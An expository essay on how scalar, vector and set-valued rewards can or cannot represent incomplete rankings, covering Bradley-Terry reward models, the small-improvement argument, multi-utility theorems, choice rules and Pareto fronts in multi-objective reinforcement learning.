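# Vector-valued, multi-objective and set-valued rewards as representations of incomplete rankings

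## Incomplete rankings and why a single reward number cannot hold them

An incomplete ranking leaves some pairs of options unranked, meaning that neither option is better and they are not equally good either. Philosophers usually illustrate this with a choice between two careers. Developers train many AI systems using a reward, usually a scalar reward, which is a single number for how good an output or a course of action is. Numbers always have an order, so a scalar reward ranks every pair of options, even if the people behind the training data had no ranking for that pair. Some researchers therefore use a list of scores (one for each value at stake), a set of acceptable utility functions, or a probability distribution over scores. It is less clear whether the incompleteness then shows in the system's behaviour, since the system still has to give one answer.

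### The four possible answers

Someone who compares A with B can reach one of four conclusions: A is better, B is better, the two are equally good (indifference), or none of these holds and A and B are incomparable, written A ∥ B. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) take this list from decision theory and apply it to reinforcement learning, the training of a system by trial and error towards higher reward. They note that earlier work on learning rewards from human comparisons mostly assumed that the judge can always state a preference, or at most allowed for ties.

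That assumption, called the axiom of completeness, is that of any two options, one is at least as good as the other. It is one of the four axioms behind John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s theorem that a rational agent acts as if maximising the expected value of a single utility function. Drago and colleagues recount that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about it, and that Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that forcing a decision on people who cannot choose violates their rationality. Aumann also developed axioms that do not require completeness. Dropping completeness but keeping transitivity (if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C) leaves a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs of options may be unranked.

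The gaps in an incomplete ranking are between options, though they are easily mistaken for gaps between values. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of apples and oranges, which differ in kind, yet a shopper may have a firm preference between any two baskets of them. Two baskets are incomparable only if the shopper neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Wang calls such options "incommensurable", as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values*. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang reserves that word for things that share no unit of measurement, though one such thing can still be better than another.

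### The small-improvement test

A person who cannot say which of two options is better may think they are equally good. One way to check is to improve one option slightly and ask again. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) compares apple pie with lemon sorbet for tastiness. Suppose someone finds neither tastier, and whipped cream would improve the pie. If the two desserts were equally tasty, the pie with cream would be tastier than the sorbet. Many people find that it isn't, in which case the original desserts were not equally tasty. More generally, if A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A and B are not equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at this argument in 1954, and Duncan Luce gave a full version in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa.

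Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, objects that the argument relies on transitivity, so someone who assumes completeness instead can use the same judgements to conclude that transitivity fails. The objection looks logically right, but it does little to help a designer of scalar rewards. The ordering of numbers is both complete and transitive, so a scalar reward cannot represent a person who holds all three judgements about A, A+ and B, whichever axiom we reject.

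Ignorance is a more serious rival explanation. Perhaps one dessert is better and the eater hasn't worked out which. Chang chose tastiness to you, right now, because your own judgement settles that question within a margin of error. If the added cream makes too small a difference to exceed that margin, more can be added. Wang argues similarly that Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, would still have faced a hard choice with an exact forecast of both outcomes. A minority of philosophers attribute all such cases to missing knowledge, and others attribute them to vagueness in words like "better". For training purposes, the useful difference is that more information should clear up ignorance, but there is no reason to expect it to resolve a conflict between values.

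Incomparability is also different from disagreement between people. If half of a group firmly prefers A and the other half firmly prefers B, nobody in the group finds the options incomparable. Wang describes the reverse case, in which a panel of ethicists all agree, with full certainty, that no single set of weights for the values at stake is correct, and every one of them finds the options incomparable.

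Chang would call the desserts *on a par* rather than incomparable. On her account, parity is a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal, in which there is a real difference between them but it favours neither. The dispute is about what to call a pair that fails the small-improvement test and what a rational person may do when faced with one. Resolving it would not help a scalar reward represent such a pair, because, as Goodman (2021) observes in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, a utility function allows only the first three relations.

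### How a reward model learns its one number

A reward model is a network that predicts how much people would like an output. To build one for a language model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and have a judge mark the better response in each pair. They then take a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as the standard architecture, at sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

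The link between the number and the judge's marks is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests that goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward. A reward gap of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the model compresses the $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities among $n$ options into $n-1$ free numbers.

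That any scalar reward ranks every pair takes two lines to show.

1. For any two options, exactly one of $r(A) > r(B)$, $r(A) < r(B)$ and $r(A) = r(B)$ is true.
2. If $r(A) = r(B)$ and $r(A^+) > r(A)$, then $r(A^+) > r(B)$, so equal scores mean indifference.

A scalar reward must rank A above B, below B or equal to B, so it cannot represent A ∥ B, where the two are incomparable. More generally, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that expressing a goal as a scalar reward rules out incomparability in that goal.

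Allowing ties does not let a single reward number represent an incomplete ranking. Statisticians extended Bradley-Terry decades ago to allow for ties, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies two of these extensions, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, to language models. In both, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes, a tie becomes more probable as the scores get closer. A tie therefore records that two options are close on one scale, not that each is far better than the other on a different scale.

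Treating two options as incomparable unless their scores differ by more than some margin $m$ works only in some cases. If only A has an improved version, A+, it can work to set B's score midway between those of A and A+. But no scores work if B also has an improved version, B+, and the ranking says that A+ beats A and B+ beats B, while A+ does not beat B and B+ does not beat A. The two wins require $r(A^+) + r(B^+)$ to exceed $r(A) + r(B)$ by more than $2m$, and the two missing wins require the difference to be at most $2m$.

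The question seldom comes up in practice because the data rarely contain the fourth answer. Developers commonly discard a comparison when the judge declines to decide, according to Drago and colleagues, or else they make the judge choose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the learner, since she may pick at random and choose differently the next time.

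Suppose such a judge finds B incomparable with both A and A+ and, when made to choose, picks B half the time against each. She picks A+ over A nine times in ten. By the criterion in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a scalar reward can reproduce a table of choices if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of options. Here they sum to 0 + 0 + ln 9, or about 2.2, so no scalar reward fits. Bradley-Terry training still returns a compromise. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit places B midway between A and A+ and predicts that A+ beats B 64% of the time and that B beats A 64% of the time. The model therefore ranks all three pairs, although the judge ranked only A+ and A. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind only makes the estimate of that ranking more precise.

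People can use Bradley-Terry without believing it is literally true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and states that it is not claiming human values are scalar. A single reward number may work well enough for pairs where people have a preference, but it causes problems for pairs where their values conflict.

### Several numbers per answer

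The obvious repair is to stop adding the values up. A vector reward is a list of numbers, one for each value dimension. Suppose judges score a language model's answers to a medical question on usefulness and caution, and three answers come back:

- A = (8, 3), useful but rather blunt about the risks
- B = (3, 8), careful but not much help
- A+ = (8.5, 3), the same as A with one more useful detail

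Option X Pareto-dominates option Y if X is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. A+ dominates A, but B is unranked against both because it neither dominates them nor is dominated by them. The Pareto front is the set of available options that no other available option dominates, here A+ and B. The same definitions apply to policies, the rules by which a trained system acts. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) notes that a vector reward yields only a partial order over policies.

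It also notes that designers usually scalarise next, turning the vector back into one number, mostly by a weighted sum. Language-model training currently uses this practice. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a setup in which an evaluator scores a response on each criterion of a rubric, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. Scalarisation is the clearest example of a collapse, a step that ranks a pair the representation had left unranked. If usefulness has weight $w$ and caution has weight $1-w$, A scores $3 + 5w$, B scores $8 - 5w$ and A+ scores $3 + 5.5w$.

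| Weight on usefulness | A | B | A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.75 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

At equal weights, A and B tie at 5.5. This is ordinary indifference, because the small improvement breaks the tie and A+ beats B with 5.75. Now suppose nobody can justify choosing 0.5 over nearby weights, so any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible (an acceptable way to weigh the two values). A+ beats B only when $w$ exceeds 5/10.5, about 0.476, and B wins below that. Within the admissible range, the ranking of A and B depends on the weight, and so does the ranking of A+ and B, but A+ always ranks above A. A unanimity rule, which ranks two options only when every admissible weight ranks them the same way, therefore passes the small-improvement test.

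A range of weights leaves fewer pairs incomparable than Pareto dominance does. An answer scored (10, 3.5) does not dominate B, since it is far less cautious, but it beats B at every admissible weight, with scores of 6.1 to 6 at the bottom of the range and 7.4 to 5 at the top. Which verdict is right depends on what people think about such answers, not on the score vectors alone. Wang argues against Pareto methods generally that two baskets can both be Pareto-optimal even when a shopper is perfectly indifferent between them, so being on the Pareto front is no evidence of incomparability. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that weighted sums treat values as mutually compensating, so that enough helpfulness can offset a severe safety violation. Using a range of weights does not avoid this problem, because it arises at every weight in the range.

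### Three tests for the designs

A single weighted sum cannot express all four answers. Neither can a design that returns "no clear winner" for both ties and conflicts. The small-improvement test is a natural way to check a design, which should rank A+ above A but leave B unranked against both.

A developer can set the range from 0.4 to 0.6 by hand, but learning it from people's judgements is harder. An even split in the data may come from indifference, a judge who lacked information, a divided population or real incomparability, and Wang argues that measures of a system's uncertainty cannot separate these either. More data helps to tell them apart. If a design leaves A and B unranked only because it has had few comparisons to learn from, the gap in the ranking will close as more arrive, which shows that it came from a lack of data rather than from incomparability.

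A system that has to output A or B can pick one without ranking it higher, so its choices need not reveal a complete ranking. *The Specification Trap* (2025) rightly argues that a Pareto front only postpones the difficulty of choosing, because taking one policy from the front requires an implicit weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision. But Amartya Sen's account of justified choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, requires only that the chosen option be no worse than the others, and A and B both qualify. Similarly, Goodman argues that an observer who sees Alice take the pie cannot infer that she thinks it at least as good as the sorbet.

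A long run of choices reveals more than a single choice. If A+ is better than A and B is incomparable to both, a system that decides between incomparable options by weighting its objectives equally will choose A+ over B every time. An observer could describe all its behaviour with one number per answer, even if the system stores several. A system that flips a coin between incomparable options will choose B about half the time against A and about half the time against A+, but will never choose A over A+. No scalar reward produces that pattern, although an observer who assumes the ranking is complete would probably attribute it to noise.

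## Sets of utility functions as representations of incomplete rankings

The weights from 0.4 to 0.6 in the medical example define a set of utility functions. A utility function gives every option a number, and each weight $w$ defines the function $u_w(x, y) = wx + (1-w)y$ for an answer with usefulness $x$ and caution $y$. Economists and decision theorists have worked out when such a set faithfully represents an incomplete ranking, so that it ranks every pair the person ranks and no others. Most of their theorems, and the most serious objection to the approach, concern lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities.

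### From one utility function to many

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) obtained a single utility function without assuming completeness. If lottery $p$ is better than lottery $q$, then $p$ has the higher expected utility, and if the two are equally good, their expected utilities are equal. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, with a weight of 0.5, A+ scores 5.75 and B scores 5.5, although the two are incomparable.

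A function like this is still useful for choosing. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, points out that any option that maximises it is maximal, meaning that no available option is better. But the function, like any scalar reward, ranks every pair, so we can't tell from it which pairs the person left unranked. Many other functions also meet Aumann's condition. One with a weight of 0.45, for example, puts B above A+.

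In his 1964 correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann reported that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the ranking, or if the Archimedean assumption (roughly, that no option is infinitely better than another) is strengthened.

The way to recover the whole ranking is to keep many functions at once. Write $x \succsim y$ for "x is at least as good as y". A set $U$ of functions is a multi-utility representation of the ranking if

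$$x \succsim y \iff u(x) \ge u(y) \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

The set determines which of four relations holds between two options. They are equally good if every function gives them equal scores, and incomparable if one function scores the first strictly higher and another scores the second strictly higher. Otherwise, one of them is better. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, credit the concept to Efe Ok, but note that von Neumann and Morgenstern had already envisaged a vector-valued utility without developing it. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, found continuous vector-valued utilities for preferences that are, in a technical sense, "not too incomplete".

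If continuity doesn't matter and there are no lotteries, a representation always exists. For each option $z$, let $u_z(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is at least as good as $z$, and 0 otherwise. If $x \succsim y$, then by transitivity $x \succsim z$ whenever $y \succsim z$, so $x$ never scores lower than $y$. If $x$ is not at least as good as $y$, then $u_y$ gives $y$ a 1 and $x$ a 0. For A, A+ and B, this produces three functions, which together rank A+ above A and leave B unranked against both. In *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, Evren and Ok (2011) found that representations exist under surprisingly weak conditions, except when the set of utility functions has to be finite.

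These step functions have little practical use because they only repeat the ranking. They also can't handle risk, because an average of zeros and ones has no particular connection with how good a lottery is.

### The theorem for lotteries

The main result for lotteries comes from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state it for a finite number of outcomes and credit Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells with it as well. It has four axioms:

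- **Reflexivity.** Every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- **Transitivity.** This holds in any partial order.
- **Independence.** $p \succsim q$ exactly when a mix of $p$ with some third lottery is at least as good as the same mix of $q$ with that lottery.
- **Continuity.** If $p_n \succsim q_n$ at every step of two converging sequences, the same holds for their limits.

A ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a convex set $U$ of utility functions (one that contains every weighted average of its members) such that

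$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_x p(x)u(x) \ge \sum_x q(x)u(x) \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

These are the standard axioms of expected utility without completeness, except that the continuity condition is slightly stronger. If the ranking is complete, a single utility function is enough.

The proof is geometric. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) uses the same idea in a version that also covers incomplete beliefs about the world.

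1. By independence, whatever two lotteries have in common cancels out. Only the difference $p - q$ matters, and only its direction, since scaling it up or down leaves the verdict unchanged.
2. By transitivity, two preferred directions add up to a third. The preferred directions therefore form a convex cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its own boundary.
3. For any direction outside the cone, there is a flat surface (a hyperplane) with the cone on one side and that direction on the other. The perpendicular to this surface assigns one number to each outcome, so it is a utility function.
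4. The set of all such functions represents the ranking. They all approve of the directions in the cone, and for each direction outside it at least one function gives a negative value.

In the medical example, the cone can be drawn in a plane because only changes in average usefulness and caution matter. A change $(\Delta x, \Delta y)$ is in the cone if $0.4\Delta x + 0.6\Delta y$ and $0.6\Delta x + 0.4\Delta y$ are both at least zero. The change from A to A+ is (0.5, 0), which is in the cone. The change from B to A is (5, −5), which gives −1 and +1, so neither it nor its reverse is in the cone. If the ranking were complete, the cone would widen to a half-plane, which has only one inward perpendicular direction.

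That calculation used only the two end weights, 0.4 and 0.6. Every weight in between is an average of these, so it can't reverse a comparison on which both ends agree. The two end weights and the full range therefore give different sets of utilities that represent the same ranking. Danan and colleagues explain that the ranking does determine a unique closed cone, generated by the utilities together with the constant functions. This means a developer can rescale any utility by a positive number, add a constant to it or include weighted averages of existing utilities without changing the ranking.

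Continuity is the most restrictive of the axioms for safety purposes. If a judge puts caution first and uses usefulness only to break ties, the resulting ranking is complete and satisfies independence, but no set of expected-utility functions represents it. The ranking violates continuity because any gain in caution, however small, outweighs any loss of usefulness, but the judge's preference reverses when the gain reaches zero. McCarthy and colleagues also show that when the space of lotteries has uncountably many dimensions, a standard form of continuity no longer guarantees a representation.

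A smaller complication arises when two options tie at the edge of the set. A and C = (9.5, 2) tie at 5.0 when the weight is 0.4, and C scores higher at every higher weight. By the formula above, C is better than A, even though one of the utilities gives them the same value. A stricter unanimity rule, which requires every utility to put C strictly higher, leaves the pair unranked. Evren studies representations of this stricter kind. Their advantage is that an option that maximises any one of the utilities is never ranked below another available option.

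### Pareto dominance as a set of utilities

Pareto dominance, introduced earlier as an alternative to a range of weights, is equivalent to using the widest possible range, from 0 to 1. If X is at least as good as Y on both dimensions, then X scores at least as high at every weight. Conversely, if X scores at least as high at every weight, it does so at weight 1, where only usefulness counts, and at weight 0, where only caution counts. The same argument works for any number of dimensions with non-negative weights. The vector of scores is the multi-utility representation, with one function per dimension.

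Narrowing the range of weights makes the ranking more complete, as in the earlier example of the answer scored (10, 3.5), until a single weight remains and everything is ranked. The Pareto fronts of policies in multi-objective reinforcement learning correspond to the widest range.

A theorem by Danan and colleagues also gives a reason to expect rankings to lie somewhere on the scale. They consider a society whose members each have complete expected-utility preferences, while the society's own preferences may be incomplete. They prove that if the society always respects its members' unanimous preferences, then a convex set of non-negative weights on the members' utilities represents its preferences. If value dimensions replace the people, the theorem implies that a range of weights represents any overall ranking that obeys the four axioms and never goes against all the dimensions at once.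 The widest range gives Pareto dominance. This argument depends on the axioms, and of these, philosophers dispute independence.

### How many utilities a ranking needs

The shortest vector reward that can represent a finite partial order has as many components as its *order dimension*, the smallest number of complete rankings that agree on exactly the pairs the partial order ranks. If A+ ranks above A, and B is not ranked against either, the order dimension is two, because the rankings A+ > A > B and B > A+ > A agree only that A+ ranks above A.

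The number of functions needed can be much larger. Suppose there are $n$ values, and for each value there is one answer that is good only on that value (a specialist) and one that is good on all the others (a generalist). With three values, the specialist on the first scores (1, 0, 0) and the generalist that lacks it scores (0, 1, 1), so these two are incomparable. Every other generalist dominates that specialist. A faithful representation needs some function that puts each specialist above the generalist that lacks its value, and no function can do this for two specialists. If one did, specialist 1 would be above generalist 1, which is above specialist 2, which is above generalist 2, which is above specialist 1. So $2n$ answers can require $n$ scores, and a reward model with fewer outputs has to get some pair wrong however much data it is trained on.

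Finding the order dimension is hard for a related reason. For every incomparable pair, some ranking must put the first option above the second, and another must put the second above the first. The task is to find the fewest rankings that meet all these requirements without creating a cycle in any of them. As in colouring a map so that no neighbours match, each choice limits later ones. There are fast algorithms for checking whether two rankings are enough. For three or more, Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

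Even more utilities may be needed if they must also work for lotteries. With two score dimensions, two linear utilities are always enough, because a cone in the plane has at most two edges. In three dimensions, a cone can have a circular cross-section, and then no finite set of linear utilities is enough. Evren notes that the set may be infinite even with finitely many outcomes. In practice, developers tend to fix the dimensions in advance by listing the values they care about, which avoids the computation but doesn't guarantee that the list is long enough.

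### Maximality and E-admissibility

A set of utilities can fail to narrow the options to one, and theorists disagree about which of the remaining options a person may choose. We can add a third answer to the medical example, M = (5.4, 5.4), which is middling on both counts and scores 5.4 at every weight.

| Weight on usefulness | A | B | M | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 | B |
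| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.4 | A and B |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 | A |

*Maximality* permits any option that no available option beats. A scores below M when the weight is under 0.48, and B scores below M when it is over 0.52. Neither beats M under every admissible weight, so a chooser may take any of the three. *E-admissibility*, the philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, permits an option only if it is best under at least one admissible utility. B is best at weights up to 0.5, and A is best at weights of 0.5 and above. E-admissibility excludes M, which is never best because A or B always scores at least 5.5.

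Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, finds this exclusion implausible, because Levi's rule permits M in a choice between M and A alone, and in a choice between M and B alone, but not when all three are available. A defender of Levi can reply that when all three are available, A or B is better than M on every weight, whereas some weights favour M over A alone. I think both points have some force, and which should prevail depends on what the utilities represent.

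Maximality depends only on the ranking, so it gives the same result for the two end weights as for the whole range. E-admissibility also depends on which set represents the ranking. If M's scores rise slightly, to (5.6, 5.6), M is the best of the three at a weight of 0.5, but not at 0.4, where B scores 6.0, or at 0.6, where A scores 6.0. Under E-admissibility, a developer who stores only the two end weights would therefore exclude M, and one who stores the whole range would permit it.

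Evren shows that, for the stricter representations described above, the two rules coincide whenever the available options include every lottery over them. An option is then maximal exactly when it is best under some utility in the set. M is no longer maximal because a coin flip between A and B beats it, and Lederman's objection starts from this point.

### The negative-dominance objection

Suppose a fair coin decides between A and B. The expected score is

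$$\tfrac{1}{2}(3 + 5w) + \tfrac{1}{2}(8 - 5w) = 5.5,$$

whatever the weight. M scores 5.4, so the lottery beats M under every admissible utility, although neither of its prizes does. This violates a principle that Lederman calls *Negative Dominance*: one lottery is better than another only if some prize in the first is better than some prize in the second. The principle is hard to give up. Whoever takes the lottery ends up with A or with B, never with an average of the two, and neither is better than M.

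One might suspect that averaging loses important information. The lottery between A and B has an average score vector of (5.5, 5.5), and so does a coin flip between (8, 8) and (3, 3). But the first always gives a high score on one value and a low score on the other, while the second gives a prize that is either plainly better or plainly worse than M. The natural response is to stop treating lotteries as equivalent to their averages when the prizes differ on several dimensions.

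Lederman shows that this response doesn't go far enough. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks, values more of each in proportion, and has no taste for or aversion to gambling. She doesn't prefer gaining four matchsticks for two marbles to what she has now, nor gaining four marbles for two matchsticks. The argument uses averages only where a single dimension varies:

1. A four-sided die gives her +4 matchsticks, −4 matchsticks, +4 marbles or −4 marbles. The gains and losses in each good balance out, so she should be indifferent between the die and keeping what she has.
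2. Now add four marbles to the outcome where she loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the outcome where she loses marbles. She should prefer this improved die to keeping what she has.
3. Two of its outcomes now give +4 marbles, with either 0 or −4 matchsticks, which averages to +4 marbles and −2 matchsticks. The other two similarly average to +4 matchsticks and −2 marbles.
4. So the improved die is as good as a coin flip between the two trades she couldn't rank against her present holdings, and she should prefer that coin flip to keeping what she has.

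The argument relies on independence as well as the single-dimension averages. Independence allows a lottery inside a larger one to be replaced by an equally good lottery. In the more technical *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Lederman proves that the same conflict arises for rankings in which two sloping lines separate the better options from the incomparable ones. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 gives such a ranking, with slopes of −2/3 and −3/2. The argument also holds if Mira is averse to risk or values each extra marble less than the last.

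Every set of expected-utility functions satisfies independence, so anyone who uses one is committed to independence. They still need to explain why a coin flip between A and B should be better than M when neither A nor B is. Lederman offers an explanation for people who think that a complete ranking exists but is indeterminate. The coin flip is better than M on every way of making the ranking determinate, so it is determinately better than M, even though it is indeterminate which of its prizes is better than M. A different explanation, which is only as convincing as Levi's rule, is that M was already impermissible in the choice among A, B and M, so it is less surprising that the coin flip is better than M.

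It is also consistent to keep Negative Dominance and reject independence. Lederman constructs a theory in which a lottery is worth its average only if all its prizes are ranked against one another. The coin flip between (8, 8) and (3, 3) is then as good as (5.5, 5.5), but the flip between A and B need not be as good as its average, and it can remain incomparable with M. The theory retains *stochastic dominance*, the principle that a lottery is better if it offers the same chances of better prizes. No set of expected-utility functions can represent the theory, which is a considerable drawback for a designer. Lederman is uncommitted, and would like to know why independence should fail for someone like Mira, who has no particular attitude to risk.

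Some defenders of incomparability want a stronger principle than Negative Dominance, and here the case against them looks better. Let B+ = (3, 8.5), and compare two lotteries on the same coin. The first gives A on heads and B on tails, and the second gives B+ on heads and A+ on tails. The second offers the same chances of improved prizes, and it scores 5.75 under every admissible weight, compared with 5.5 for the first. But the two prizes are incomparable whichever way the coin lands, so either lottery might seem permissible. The philosopher Caspar Hare introduced this puzzle as "opaque sweetening". *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that a rational person must take the improved lottery, and using a set of utilities gives the same verdict. Negative Dominance doesn't conflict with this verdict, because A+ is better than A even though the two arise on different sides of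 the coin.

The most radical reply is to give up incomparability. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use Negative Dominance to argue for this in a case with two people. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if the artist's life is slightly improved. In one lottery, a coin flip decides which person becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In the other, both get the improved artist's life on heads and the banker's life on tails. The second lottery is better for each person, because it gives them the same chance of being a banker and a better life if they become an artist. But every outcome of the second lottery is incomparable with every outcome of the first. So either Negative Dominance is false, or a lottery can be better for everyone without being better overall, or the two lives are comparable.

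Tarsney and colleagues think that defenders of incomparability would most naturally reject Negative Dominance, especially if they understand incomparability as indeterminacy between complete rankings. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman considers the puzzle some evidence for completeness, but not strong evidence. Lotteries may be harder to rank than their prizes, just as people can agree on what each pile of dollar bills is worth but disagree about what a gamble is worth. Critics of incompleteness also have money-pump arguments, which concern sequences of trades rather than single lotteries.

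### What the utilities stand for

The theorems don't determine what the functions in the set represent. Nau lists several reasons to drop completeness, including partial information about a person's preferences, limits on the person's powers of discrimination, and disagreement among several decision-makers. The mathematics is the same in each case, so a set of utilities doesn't prove incomparability. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, find that even philosophers who agree that missing knowledge doesn't explain hard cases still dispute whether those cases involve incomparability, an unconventional relation such as parity, or indeterminacy about which ordinary relation holds.

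Wlodek Rabinowicz explains value through the preferences a person may reasonably have. A is better than B if preferring A is rationally required, and the two are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. On this account, each admissible utility function represents a preference ordering that a reasonable person could adopt, and the unanimity rule identifies the preferences that are rationally required of everyone. E-admissibility fits this account well, since no permissible complete ordering in the example puts M first.

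In a 2022 paper, Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz use the permissible orderings to define degrees of commensurability, so that one option can be close to better than another. Some designs for reward-model ensembles borrow this idea. If the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 all count equally, A+ beats B under about 62% of them and A beats B under 50%. The 62% is not the probability that A+ is better, and it depends on counting equal stretches of the weight scale equally, which nothing in the ranking justifies. A system that always picked the option with the higher percentage would choose A+ over B every time, collapsing their incomparability into a preference for A+.

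Rabinowicz allows permissible orderings to leave some pairs unranked, and calls two items "incomparable" only if every permissible ordering leaves them unranked. A set of ordinary utility functions cannot represent such pairs, because each function ranks everything. It can represent reasonable disagreement over A and B, but representing a pair on which no preference is permissible would require a set of partial orders.

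John Broome holds that hard cases are cases of vagueness. "Better", like "bald", has no precise boundary, and in these cases it is indeterminate whether A is better than B, worse than B or equally good. Each utility function is then one way of making "better" precise. Under each of them one of these three relations holds, so strictly speaking no options are incomparable, and the unanimity rule yields only the determinate comparisons. Of the possible readings, this one makes Negative Dominance easiest to give up. It also counts against M, because on every way of making "better" precise some other available option is better than M, although it is indeterminate which one.

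Ruth Chang's parity is the worst fit for a set of utilities. For Chang, parity is a relation in its own right, so A and B being on a par doesn't consist in some acceptable rankings favouring A and others favouring B. A set can still reproduce parity's structure. Ryan Doody notes in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that parity is not transitive. The gaps left by the unanimity rule aren't transitive either, since A is unranked against B and B against A+, yet A+ is better than A. But a set records parity only as a disagreement between functions, and it would record a complete failure of comparison in the same way. A designer who accepts Chang's distinction would need to store an extra label for each unranked pair. That designer would also have less reason to exclude M. If M is on a par with A and with B, its failure to come first under any single weight may be due more to the choice of weights as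 a representation than to M itself.

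## Pareto fronts in multi-objective reinforcement learning

The examples so far involved scoring single answers. When a system acts over many steps, we rank policies instead, and a policy's scores are averages over everything that might happen while it runs. Multi-objective reinforcement learning is the study of finding good policies when each step earns several rewards instead of one.

### Multi-objective decision processes

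Researchers describe these problems with a *multi-objective Markov decision process*, which *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces to work by D. J. White in 1982. It has these parts:

- a set of states and a set of actions
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
- a probability distribution over starting states
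- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less
- a reward function $\mathbf{R}$ that gives $k$ numbers for each state and action, one per objective

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and not on what happened earlier. If $\mathbf{G}$ is the discounted total of the reward vectors in one run, the vector return of a policy $\pi$ is the average of $\mathbf{G}$ over runs:

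$$\mathbf{J}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{G}] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \mathbf{R}(s_t, a_t)\Big] = (J_1(\pi), \dots, J_k(\pi)).$$

*Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the return puts all policies in a complete order when there is only one objective. When there are several, Pareto dominance usually leaves many pairs of policies unranked.

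The meaning of an unranked pair depends on why nobody has fixed the weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a transport authority that wants to reduce both delays and pollution. If each has a price that changes daily, the authority can compute a set of policies in advance and use the day's prices to pick one. The ranking is complete once those prices are known, so pairs are unranked only because nobody knows the prices yet. But if a faster train line would spoil a beautiful view, the authority may be unable to put a number on the loss, and the unranked pairs are then much closer to being incomparable.

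The same algorithms work in both cases. Roijers and colleagues also assume that whoever picks the final policy applies some function, even if only implicitly, that turns each policy's vector into one number. Under that assumption, the user's ranking is complete, and the set contains the policies that might turn out to be best. So under the most common interpretation, these methods don't represent incomparability, although mathematically they could.

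### Solving once per weight vector

The simplest way to find a set of policies is to reuse ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. Choose a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, with non-negative weights that sum to 1.
2. Replace each reward vector with the single number $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{R}$.
3. Train a policy on that reward and record its vector return.
4. Repeat with other weights, then delete any policy that another one dominates.

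This works because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums, so maximising the scalar reward also maximises $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{J}(\pi)$.

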